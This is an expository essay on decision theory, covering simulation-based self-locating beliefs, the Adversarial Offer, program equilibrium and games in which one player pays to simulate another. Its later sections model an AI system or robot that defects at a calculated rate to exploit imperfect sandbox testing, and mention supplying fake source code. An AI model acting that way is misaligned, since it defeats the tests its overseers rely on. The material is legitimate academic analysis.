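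If Dorothea expects to cooperate and counts only the instances in which the drug doesn't affect her reasoning, the expected number of such instances is about 2.49. Cooperating is then better by 0.8/2.49, or about 0.32. The number of simulations again depends on her policy, but now the dependence is causal, because a simulation that cooperates ends the sampling. Dorothea can keep a single view of how Theodora works. Nothing suggests that a real twin thinks like this, but the example shows that Dorothea doesn't have to give up a literal belief in simulations because of the square root alone.

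GGT provides no such belief, and it also weakens the earlier answer about whose interests the agent serves. That answer relied on Dorothea supposing that she might be a simulation of herself, not that she might be Theodora. Under GGT, she gives credence to being at Theodora's own decision point, yet the calculation still uses Dorothea's utility function there. If that credence is a belief about who she is, she must explain why she would keep her own preferences in her sister's position. If it is only a weight in a calculation, she has nothing to explain, but she loses her original reason for cooperating.

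## Where simulation-based beliefs fail

GSGT, LSGT and GGT all require that the behaviour of the agent's counterparts change smoothly with the agent's policy. The sampling approximation still works if that behaviour has corners, but not if it has jumps. Cooper and colleagues prove that if jumps are possible, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs always supports the ex ante optimal policy. Their results also fail if the agent and its simulations cannot randomise separately. Even where the mathematics works, the beliefs themselves are hard to accept.

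### A predictor who reacts to any chance at all

In the proof, a predictor examined the agent yesterday and poisoned a bottle of wine if her policy gave any positive probability to drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, leaving the wine is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. If she drinks with probability p, the wine is safe when p = 0 and poisoned when p > 0, so the ex ante value of her policy is −100p. The only optimal policy is therefore never to drink.

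Suppose a causalist expects to follow this policy, and is unsure whether she is the drinker or is somehow in the predictor's position. If she is in the predictor's position, nothing she does matters, because nobody will drink the wine. If she is the drinker, the predictor has foreseen that she will abstain, so the wine is good and drinking it gains 1. Any credence in being the drinker therefore makes her want to drink, so the optimal policy is not ratifiable.

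The theorem applies to every theory of self-locating beliefs that is "faithful" and not "fanciful". Under a faithful theory, an agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and believes that choosing an act in that position makes the copy more likely to take it. Without this condition, the agent could deny that she might be the person holding the bottle. A fanciful theory sometimes gives credence to a position that has no chance of occurring under the agent's policy. For example, an abstainer who thinks her wine may be poisoned has a fanciful belief, because she knows that the predictor poisons wine only for people who might drink it. GGT is faithful and not fanciful wherever the dependence function is differentiable, so rival theories need only meet conditions that GGT already meets there.

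Allowing fanciful beliefs could justify abstaining, but the beliefs would have to be extreme. Let c be the agent's credence that the wine is poisoned, given that she is the drinker. Drinking is then worth (1 − c) − 100c, so she abstains if c is at least 1/101. With a milder poison whose disutility is only 1, she would need a credence of at least 1/2, and with a disutility of 0.01, about 0.99. Never drinking is the only optimal policy in all these cases. Cooper and colleagues do not let self-locating beliefs depend on utilities, which is sensible, since how much someone dislikes an outcome is no evidence of where she is. The same credence would therefore have to work for every poison, and only c = 1 does, so the agent would have to be certain that the wine is poisoned while knowing that it is not.

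An appendix to the 2024 paper shows another problem with allowing a theory to be fanciful. A dependant chooses 0 or 1 on two occasions, and its probability of choosing 1 is the agent's own probability rounded down to the nearest tenth. Never choosing 1 is worth 0, choosing it once is worth 1, and choosing it twice is worth u. For any u between −2 and about −0.86, every policy from 0.3 up to 0.4 is optimal. To support these policies, a theory must leave the agent indifferent between 0 and 1 for all those values of u. Since her beliefs cannot vary with u, she can be indifferent for all of them only if she thinks her act has no effect on what the dependant does. The same reasoning applies to every other randomised policy, so the theory permits all of them and gives no guidance. Finer rounding does not solve the problem, even when the dependant is almost an exact copy.

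How much this matters depends on whether real counterparts jump. Suppose the predictor of the wine drinker instead watches N independent simulations of her, and poisons the wine if any of them drinks. The ex ante value is then

p(101(1 − p)ᴺ − 100).

With one simulation, the best policy is to drink with probability 1/202, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. With N simulations, where N is large, the probability is about 1/(202N). It shrinks towards zero as N grows but never reaches it, because no finite number of observed acts is enough to distinguish someone who never drinks from someone who very rarely does. A predictor would need direct access to the policy to react to the difference.

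### The Adversarial Offer

The framework's other main assumption is that the agent and the dependants make separate random draws once their policies are fixed. The Adversarial Offer, an example that shows why this assumption is needed, began as an argument against causal decision theory. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller with two boxes priced at $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

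Whichever box the buyer takes contains money with probability 0.25, so buying loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25 on average. An evidentialist therefore buys nothing. A causalist treats the contents as settled and assigns probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂ to the seller having predicted no purchase, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 then contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more, and buying that box seems to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. The causalist buys it, but regrets the purchase once he treats his own choice as evidence about the prediction.

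Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The causalist foresees that he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

The seller does not need to predict very accurately. If she is right only 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. A causalist then expects to gain at least 5 cents by buying, but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are fairly predictable even in rock-paper-scissors, where being predictable makes them lose. A seller who had the source code of a deterministic computer program could predict it perfectly.

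Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument relies on a poor version of CDT, in which the buyer evaluates the boxes by the probabilities he held before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version in which an option must still look best at the moment of choice. Buying box 1 fails that test, because a buyer who has settled on it expects the money to be in box 2. Buying nothing also fails, because the buyer then expects both boxes to be full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz says he could understand the view that rationality then neither permits nor forbids any option.

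This is a good answer to the original offer, but the seller can change the terms. Oesterheld and Conitzer let her leave both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. No option is then ratifiable, not even randomising. She can also watch for a coin toss and empty the boxes if she sees one. Randomising then causes a loss, so the causalist goes back to picking a box without randomising.

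Other causalists question what such losses prove. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, examines a closely related case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells and argues that CDT recommends the gamble only to risk-neutral people, so a risk-averse causalist can take the safe option. But Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, so their case still needs a separate answer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, notes that for almost any two theories there is some case where one earns more on average than the other, and describes a series of choices in which evidentialists predictably do worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that one can always invent a problem that rewards people for using a particular theory. They think the Adversarial Offer is more troubling because the causalist hands over money when he could have declined and lost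 nothing.

### When the real and simulated buyers cannot randomise separately

Simulation-based beliefs seem well suited to this problem because they give the buyer a causal reason to care about the prediction. Cooper and colleagues consider a seller who predicts by running one simulation of the buyer. If the simulation takes a box, she puts $3 in the other box. If it takes neither, she puts $3 in a randomly chosen box.

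When the two buyers randomise separately, the best ex ante policy is to take each box with probability 1/2. The real buyer then picks the full box half the time and gains $0.50 on average. This policy is also the only ratifiable one for a causalist who uses GT.

Now suppose the simulated buyer always does exactly what the real one does, as it would if both were programs run from the same random seed. A buyer who takes a box always finds it empty and loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. But that policy is not ratifiable:

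- If the buyer is the simulation and expects the real buyer to take nothing, his act makes no difference, because nobody will open the boxes.
- If he is the real buyer and expects the simulation to have taken nothing, each box holds $3 with probability 1/2, and buying one gains $0.50.

Any credence in being the real buyer is enough to favor buying. The abstainer with the wine was in the same position, because expecting to abstain made the predictor's act irrelevant and left the temptation to drink as the only consideration.

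In their proof for the absentminded driver, Piccione and Rubinstein could ignore the chance that a small shift ε in the policy changes two acts in the same run. When the real buyer and the simulation share randomness, any change in the buyer's act comes with the same change in the simulation's, so the chance of changing both is of order ε, which is too large to ignore. The $1 loss occurs only when both take the same box, so a causalist who considers one act at a time, holding the other fixed, never counts it.

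Cooper and colleagues also try giving up ratifiability, but find no expectation about his own behaviour that a causalist could start with that would lead him to decline, as long as he does not treat his own existence as evidence about what the other buyer does. Whichever box he thinks he is less likely to take has at least an even chance of being full, so if he is the real buyer, he prefers taking it to declining. If he is the simulation, he never strictly prefers declining. The independence assumption therefore cannot simply be dropped, and Cooper and colleagues offer no alternative set of beliefs for agents who share their random draws.

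### Sampling acts or reading the policy

The framework assumes that a counterpart observes individual acts drawn from the agent's policy. A predictor with access to a program's source code could instead run it once and compute the exact probability of each act. Cooper and colleagues therefore consider letting the agent imagine that the predictor reads the policy directly. An agent in the predictor's mind who chose box 2 would then be treated as having a policy of always taking box 2.

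They test this idea on another version of the Adversarial Offer, with a predictor who behaves as if she runs four simulations that randomise separately. If all four take the same box, she puts $3 in the other one. If all four take neither, she puts $3 in a random box. If they differ, she leaves both boxes empty. Let p be the probability that the agent takes a box, and θ the share of those purchases that go to box 1. The ex ante value is

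−p + 1.5p(1 − p)⁴ + 3p⁵θ(1 − θ)(θ³ + (1 − θ)³).

The agent pays $1 with probability p. The next term is her average return when all four simulations decline, and the last is her return when all four take the same box and she takes the other. The best policy earns about one cent. It takes a box with probability about 0.046 and splits the purchases between the boxes about 0.21 to 0.79, in either order.

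Sampling makes this policy ratifiable. If the agent is real, taking a box gains about 24 cents, because the simulations have probably all declined and left $3 in one of the boxes. If she is one of the simulations, taking a box almost certainly leaves both boxes empty. This costs about 6 cents, because the real agent would otherwise have had a small chance of buying the box with the money. There are four simulations for each real agent, so the gain and the losses cancel, and she has no reason to change her policy.

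With direct reading, they do not cancel. Suppose the agent usually prefers box 1 when she buys. If she is real, box 2 is slightly more likely to be full, so she should take box 2. If she is in the predictor's mind, choosing box 2 guarantees that box 1, which the real agent is more likely to buy, contains $3. In both positions she prefers a policy of always taking box 2, so the best policy is not ratifiable, whatever credence she gives to each position.

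The uneven split makes these preferences strict, although it is worth only about a millionth of a cent more than an even split. An even split with the same p would not be ratifiable under direct reading either, because the real agent would still gain 24 cents by buying. A simulated purchase would always leave $3 in one of the boxes, so nothing would offset that gain.

The example is a good reason to model the predictor as sampling if the aim is to reach the optimal policy, but it gives the agent no reason to believe that the predictor samples. An agent who knows that the predictor read the probabilities from her source code must still divide her credence as if there were four simulations, and Cooper and colleagues do not explain why she should.

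### Beliefs chosen to justify an answer

That gap leads to a broader complaint that the framework works backwards. Cooper and colleagues take the ex ante optimal policy as the right answer and look for beliefs that would lead a causalist to accept it. They say openly that they are looking for beliefs that "justify good policies".

Simulation-based beliefs must not depend on utilities, so nobody can adjust them to suit particular payoffs. The same credences must work for every set of prizes that could accompany a given dependence function, and the impossibility theorem shows that this is a real constraint. But the dependence function already specifies how the counterpart's behaviour varies with the agent's, which a causalist considers irrelevant. Given that function, anyone can calculate the slope of ex ante utility and find the ratifiable policies, including some bad ones, without any beliefs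 about location. The beliefs add a justification only if the agent has some other reason to hold them.

Neal starts from such a reason, the predictor's method, and gives up the ex ante optimal policy when the predictor does not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave the mechanism open. Their main defence is to suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves as it does. They do not argue that the weights in GGT measure the probability of being anyone in particular.

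Even the literal simulation argument has a related weakness. Neal's list of uncontroversial conditions for Newcomb's problem includes that someone fills the boxes before the chooser deliberates, so the chooser's thoughts cannot affect the contents. A chooser who might be a simulation has to doubt this. Neal acknowledges that the case may seem to break the rules of the problem, then asks what to do if one accepts it as legitimate. A causalist can reply that CDT has given the right answer to a different problem.

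The beliefs are also not unique. Dorothea was free to choose her weights, and explicit simulation models have the same problem. A chooser in Newcomb's problem can model a perfect predictor as running one simulation, or as running ten and ignoring nine. The predictor behaves identically in both models, but with ten simulations the chooser's credence in being real falls from 1/2 to 1/11, and the advantage of one-boxing falls from $499,500 to about $90,800. Cooper and colleagues note that any decision problem that has GSGT beliefs has infinitely many sets of them. They also concede that GGT is not strictly a theory of belief until someone specifies which weights to use in each problem. They answer that every permitted set leads to the same ratifiable policies.

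This is a full answer if the credences are only a means of choosing a policy, but not if they are supposed to be beliefs. A person who wonders how surprised she should be to learn that she is real will get a different answer from each model, and the framework gives her no reason to prefer one. Real simulations would settle the question, because their number would be a fact about the predictor.

### Someone in different shoes

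Most theories of self-locating belief let a person doubt which of several positions she is in only if the positions look the same to her. Cooper and colleagues drop this restriction. In their example, a twin prisoner's dilemma, the twins wear shoes of different colours. If a causalist twin sees that her shoes are red and concludes that she cannot be the twin in blue ones, she sees only what she would lose by cooperating. She therefore defects, even if the colour has no influence on how either twin decides.

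To cooperate, the twin in red shoes must give some credence to being in a position where her shoes are blue. By ordinary standards this is a mistake, because she can see that her shoes are red. Cooper and colleagues defend it partly on the grounds that CDT would otherwise miss the ex ante optimal policy, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts that CDT should reach that policy. They also do not want to assume from the outset what a simulated agent sees, and they add that a predictor may simulate an agent several times with different observations.

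The second explanation is stronger, but it helps GSGT more than GGT. Under GSGT, the twin in red can suppose that her sister is simulating a person in red shoes, and nothing she sees counts against this. GGT has no simulations, so she assigns her credence to her sister's own decision point, where the shoes are blue. The paper extends GGT to agents with several possible observations by treating the policy for each observation separately while holding the others fixed. The optimal policies remain ratifiable, but the extension does not require the agent to rule out positions where the occupant sees something different from what the agent sees.

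Other theorists avoid the strange belief by changing how the agent chooses. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a policy-based form of CDT, in which the agent evaluates whole policies and treats predictions and simulations as depending on them. The agent doesn't have to think she might be anyone else, but she must ignore some of what she has observed. Barnett grants that this is counterintuitive but argues that it becomes a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances.

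Oesterheld and Conitzer find a difficulty with one simple version of this approach, in which a causalist follows whatever policy she would have wanted to commit to before her first decision. Suppose that on Thursday she decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans her, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's boxes. A commitment on Thursday could have affected the scan, so she takes one box. If she had no peppermint decision to make, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would take both boxes. Her choice of boxes therefore depends on whether she faced an earlier decision that seems irrelevant to it. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem because their ex ante standard does not depend on when the agent's first decision occurs, but this is possible only because they define the standard evidentially.

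### An optimum that depends on evidence

Cooper and colleagues call one-boxing ex ante optimal even when the predictor works from the agent's DNA. They describe their standard as equivalent to a causal standard applied from a point of view where all the dependence is causal. In the DNA case, this would mean imagining an agent who could choose its genes before it was born. A causalist may fairly ask why a choice that nobody had should determine what is rational now.

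Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Cooper and colleagues do define it, but Sjölander defines it very differently, as how well people would do if an outside intervention, such as education or public policy, made everyone follow a given theory. If such an intervention taught adults to take one box, it would not change what a predictor had already read in their genes, so each of them would lose $1,000. Neither definition is neutral, so a causalist can accept that CDT can reach the evidential optimum without accepting that it should.

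The evidential definition can also reproduce the case Nozick used against evidential reasoning, in which a person gives up scholarship because an interest in it is a sign of a disease gene. The framework's definition of a dependant does not exclude genes. Suppose an academic career is worth 10, the disease costs 100, and the person's chance of having the gene is 0.6 if she chooses scholarship and 0.2 if she chooses baseball. She can model the gene as a dependant that samples one of her acts, and give credence 1/2 to being that sample. Choosing scholarship gains 10 if she is herself and loses 40 if she is the sample, an average loss of 15. A causalist with these beliefs chooses baseball, although her choice does not affect her genes.

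She could avoid this conclusion with the evidentialists' reply that her liking for scholarship is already all the evidence she will get. The dependence function would then be flat and the gene would have no weight. But the framework would then rely on the same defence as EDT. Cooper and colleagues mention that other one-boxing theories often try to avoid trouble with medical cases, but they give no rule for deciding when a correlation should count as dependence.

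Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that an agent should use EDT to the extent that she believes facts outside her influence determine her act, and CDT otherwise. Someone who is certain that her genes and other such facts settle her choice would therefore take one box, even if she doesn't think she might be a simulation.

Kment discusses Arif Ahmed's bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together ruled out the agent raising her arm now. She is certain that the past determines everything she does. Raising her arm pays $10 if the past ruled it out and loses $1 otherwise. Keeping it down pays $1 if the past ruled out raising it and loses $10 otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends raising the arm, because this is $9 better whatever the past was. But she is sure to lose $1 if she raises it and to gain $1 if she keeps it down. Kment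 agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down.

Simulation-based beliefs can also support this choice if the agent treats yesterday's universe as an exact copy of herself. She gives credence 1/2 to being in its position and expects to keep her arm down. Raising it would gain her $9 if she is herself, but "raising it" in the universe's position would turn a $1 gain into a $10 loss. On average, raising it would lose her $1, so she keeps it down. The arithmetic is the same as for a twin or a predictor, but here she has to believe that she might be the state of the universe at noon yesterday.

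## Players who simulate each other, 2004 to 2025

An agent with simulation-based beliefs takes as given how its counterpart responds. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor fills the boxes by a fixed rule, and whether another rule would suit the predictor better is not considered. But a counterpart with her own aims chooses how to respond, and she would like the agent to expect cooperation while she defects. Game theorists have studied several settings in which such players can predict or resemble each other. In all of these settings, a prediction can support cooperation only if neither player would prefer to respond differently.

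### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered games in which each player submits a computer program to act for them. The idea starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each program can read the others' text before it picks an act. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, so no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing the concept in 1988 and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

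Tennenholtz's simplest program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it in the small game, where a player can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2, each earns 1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

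A causalist can accept this without special beliefs, because the other program reads the submitted text before acting. The choice of program therefore has an ordinary causal effect on what the other program does.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which describes every outcome these equilibria can support. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she replies as well as she can. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as nobody gets less than her threat point. The programs all contain the same target outcome, and if one player's text differs, the others play a strategy that holds that player to her threat point.

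The threat point in the small game is 0, so one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for payoffs of 0.2 and 1.4. This outcome is stable because any other program would give the first player 0 or less. Readable programs therefore allow both cooperation and stable but unequal agreements.

These equilibria are brittle because they depend on identical text. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that a stray space can break one, as can writing the same rule in reverse order ("if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate"). If two people had the same idea independently but wrote it differently, their programs would defect against each other. They could agree on a text beforehand, but this is harder if they write their programs at different times and for more complicated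 tasks. Looser tests of the text can be fooled. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words, and the winner, as he remembers it, contained the words and defected anyway.

One remedy is to have programs search for proofs about each other. For example, a program might cooperate if it can prove the statement "if this program cooperates, the other one will too". When it faces a copy of itself, the two halves of the statement are equivalent, so the proof is easy, even if the copies' code is spaced differently. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

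### Copying a simulated opponent

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) used simulation instead of proof. Two programs that each simulate the other and copy the result would run forever. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the simulated act.

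When two of these programs meet, each run of a program either ends the chain, with probability ε, or starts another simulation. The probability of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, the program that simulated it copies this move, and so on back to the real players. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, however small ε is.

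To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose one player submits some other program, which cooperates with probability q when it faces Oesterheld's. The simulated version also cooperates with probability q, so Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the small game, the player who submitted the other program earns

2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, the expected payoff rises with q, so the best reply is to always cooperate, which earns 1. With ε = 0.1, always defecting earns only 0.2. If ε is above 1/2, Oesterheld's program cooperates so often without simulating its opponent that defecting earns more.

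The expression ε + (1 − ε)q is also a dependence function of the kind that simulation-based beliefs can handle. Imagine that the opponent is a causalist who decides only when the program runs her, and who wants points for her real self. She expects one real instance of herself and 1 − ε simulated ones. Cooperating gains 2 points if she is simulated and loses 1 if she is real, so with Generalised Thirding the average advantage of cooperating is

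[2(1 − ε) − 1]/(2 − ε) = (1 − 2ε)/(2 − ε).

This is positive when ε is below 1/2, as before. A player who submits a program in advance reaches the same answer without having to consider whether she is a simulation.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program, the simulated opponent takes the place of the previous round. Other repeated-game strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move can become programs in the same way, and they keep properties such as how far an opponent can exploit them. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's loses only ε points on average in the small game.

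Oesterheld's program responds to its opponent's behaviour and ignores the code, so harmless differences in the code don't matter. It can play against a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse. It also cooperates with the proof-searching program described above. That program can prove that if it cooperates, Oesterheld's will too, so it cooperates, and Oesterheld's program copies it.

A small ε takes a lot of computing time because the programs keep simulating each other without producing new information. The program also cooperates with opponents that cooperate unconditionally, although defecting against them would earn 2 points instead of 1. Filan, the interviewer, considered this a serious flaw because most things in the world, such as water bottles, do not respond to how one treats them.

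Oesterheld replied that an unconditional cooperator may be riskier to exploit than it looks. A player could choose at random from a hierarchy of programs. The first always cooperates, and each later program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that seems to be facing the first may be inside a simulation run by the second, in which case defecting would be a mistake. There is no reason to suspect this of a water bottle, but whether to suspect it of another person's program depends on how likely its author is to have thought of such a scheme. Oesterheld would mostly try to exploit unconditional cooperators in a tournament, where many entries do not work as intended.

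### Three or more players

Oesterheld's program may never finish when it has two opponents to simulate. Each simulation stops with probability ε but can otherwise start two more, so when ε is small their number can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that for ε below 1/2 the process ends with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1 in 9 when ε is 0.1.

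Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the problem and works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where defecting punishes everyone. It does not work in games where the punishment must fall on one particular player, because a program that simulates player 2 and gets a defection cannot determine whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it acts at once. If the count is 3, it simulates every player, including itself, three times, with the first one, two and then three numbers removed from the list. These simulations have counts of 2, 1 and 0, so no chain of simulations can be longer than three. Their results look like the history of three earlier rounds of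 a repeated game, and the program replies as a repeated-game strategy would. It cannot determine how many rounds come after its own, and therefore whether it is real or simulated.

Many of these simulations are duplicates. If the programs store the results instead of recomputing them, the average running time is finite.

With the shared list, Cooper and colleagues obtain a full folk theorem. Simulation-based programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach, even by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player gets strictly more than her threat point. To match a repeated game exactly, the players must agree in advance to use the same list and the same ε, and their programs must treat the use of private random numbers as an offence. If the players choose different values of ε, their programs still halt, but the correspondence with a repeated game no longer holds.

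Without a shared list, each program runs its simulations on its own random numbers. The folk theorem for independently randomising players is unchanged if payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's act. The small game has this property. In other games, the results depend on the details of the simulations.

In one trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. If player 1 simulates player 2's program once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair, a program that is greedy with probability g gives player 2 an expected payoff of (1 − g)(2 + 4g). This at first rises with g, so player 2 gains by being greedy occasionally. If player 1 instead runs two simulations with independent random numbers and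 requires both to be fair, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − g)²(2 + 4g). This is highest at g = 0, so player 2 does best to submit a program that is always fair. Player 1 can run any number of simulations here because player 2's program never simulates anyone.

More samples cannot solve every problem, as an example with three pirates shows. If all three cooperate, each gets 10 gold pieces. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. If any two hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one pirate trying to hire a lawyer alone cannot stop a defector, so two pirates have to act together to punish the third. Defecting in return does not hurt pirate 1, because the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each.

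Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4 and makes the same choice in every simulation that a given opponent runs. Each of the other two programs then detects a defection at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other and of pirate 1's actual choice. If they hire lawyers whenever they detect a defection, pirate 1 still averages 10.75 gold pieces, because often neither program hires them. If they defect instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages exceed the 10 pieces pirate 1 would get from universal cooperation, so universal cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

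Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain it without shared randomness, provided they do not punish anyone by running forever. Each program in effect has a time step, given by the depth of its simulations, and it can detect a deviation only if the deviation begins at an earlier time step. Let t be the latest time step that pirate 1 reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose that pirate 1 defects from t onwards. To deter this, pirate 2 must detect the defection at least 3/4 of the time, and so must reach step t + 1 at least that often. But pirate 2 could then defect from t + 1 onwards, and to deter that, pirate 1 would have to reach step t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the choice of t.

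Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can sustain cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness, because each program detects a changed text with certainty. Simulation is more robust, but it cannot sustain some of the equilibria that text matching can. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria simulation can sustain.

### Paying to learn the other player's act

In program games, every player can read every other player's code for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and at a cost. In its main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If she trusts the system and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses all her savings and Bobble gains $150,000.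 If she walks out, neither gains anything. Without simulation, she expects Bobble to have the system defect, so she walks out.

Bobble then shares part of the code, so Alice can spend $7,000 to have a programmer run the system in a sandbox and learn what it will do. The system cannot react to being in the sandbox. Cooperation is still imperfect, because if Bobble always made the system cooperate, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it without checking, and Bobble would then want it to defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides randomise.

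Let d be the probability that the system defects. A test saves Alice $100,000 whenever the system would have defected, so she is indifferent between testing and trusting blindly when

100,000d = 7,000,

or d = 7%. Bobble earns $25,000 from cooperation whether or not Alice tests, and $150,000 from defection if she trusts blindly. It is therefore indifferent when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150 = 1/6, and she tests the other 5/6 of the time. Alice expects to gain 0.93 × 25,000 − 7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble expects $25,000. But there are also equilibria in which Bobble defects with high probability and Alice walks out without testing.

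If the test were cheaper, Alice would still run it with probability 5/6, because that probability depends only on Bobble's payoffs. The lower price would reduce the rate of defection. At any price above $20,000, Alice would do better to walk out than to test.

Kovařík and colleagues extend the example to what they call generalised trust games, in which both players would do strictly better than in any Nash equilibrium if the player who might be simulated could publicly commit to an act. They prove that, apart from some cases with ties, simulation adds an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any in the original game, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In these games, lack of trust in one player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulation helps to remove it.

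In other games, simulation can harm either player or both. It never benefits the simulated player in a zero-sum game, and it can harm the simulator even when it is free and voluntary. Kovařík and colleagues give a game in which the simulated player, Beth, has a dominant act. The simulator's best reply to it earns the simulator 2 and Beth 1. If Beth can count on the simulator to simulate her before acting, she can choose her other act, and the simulator's best reply then earns the simulator 1 and Beth 2.

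In one example, cheap simulation leaves both players worse off. One person proposes a joint business that would be worth 100 to each, and the partner would keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first person could steal the money by guessing the password, but a wrong guess means jail. Without simulation, the first person doesn't guess, and the business goes ahead. If simulation is cheap, the first person can use it to learn which password the partner will choose. She foresees the theft and declines, so neither gets the 100.

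All these results assume that the simulation is accurate and that the simulated system cannot tell it from the real situation. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

### Learning only the probabilities

Alice's test shows the act itself, including the outcome of any random draw. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, asked what happens if a test shows only the probability of each act. Bob now submits a robot to deal with Alice. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each gains $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and he gains $100,000. Testing the robot costs her $2,000.

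Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing the test. If the robot cooperates with probability r, trusting it is worth 20,000r − 100,000(1 − r) to Alice, which is positive as long as r is above 5/6. Bob therefore has a reason to lower r to about 5/6, where Alice gains almost nothing from trusting the robot and cannot recover the $2,000. She then has no reason to test, and without tests the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

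Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers games where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting and never picks a reply when another would be better for both players. In these games, letting the simulator learn only the probabilities never adds an equilibrium that is better for both. The simulated player can always adjust the probabilities until the simulator is no better off than she could guarantee for herself without trusting the other player.

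Such a test can help if Alice has an intermediate option that the robot cannot distinguish from full trust. Suppose that under partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. After a test, she prefers full trust only if r is at least 15/17, or about 88%. Bob would gain less from partial trust, so he has a reason to keep r from falling below this level, where trust is still worth about $5,900 to Alice.

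In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits an always-defecting robot 8% of the time and otherwise submits one that cooperates with probability 15/17. Alice tests about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without testing. She expects to gain about $3,400, and Bob about $17,200.

The password is also protected because the test reveals only the probabilities of the partner's acts. If the partner's program draws the password at random, knowing the probabilities does not help a thief, so the business can go ahead. In some games, therefore, both players are better off when one learns only the probabilities of the other's acts, but not when one learns the act itself.

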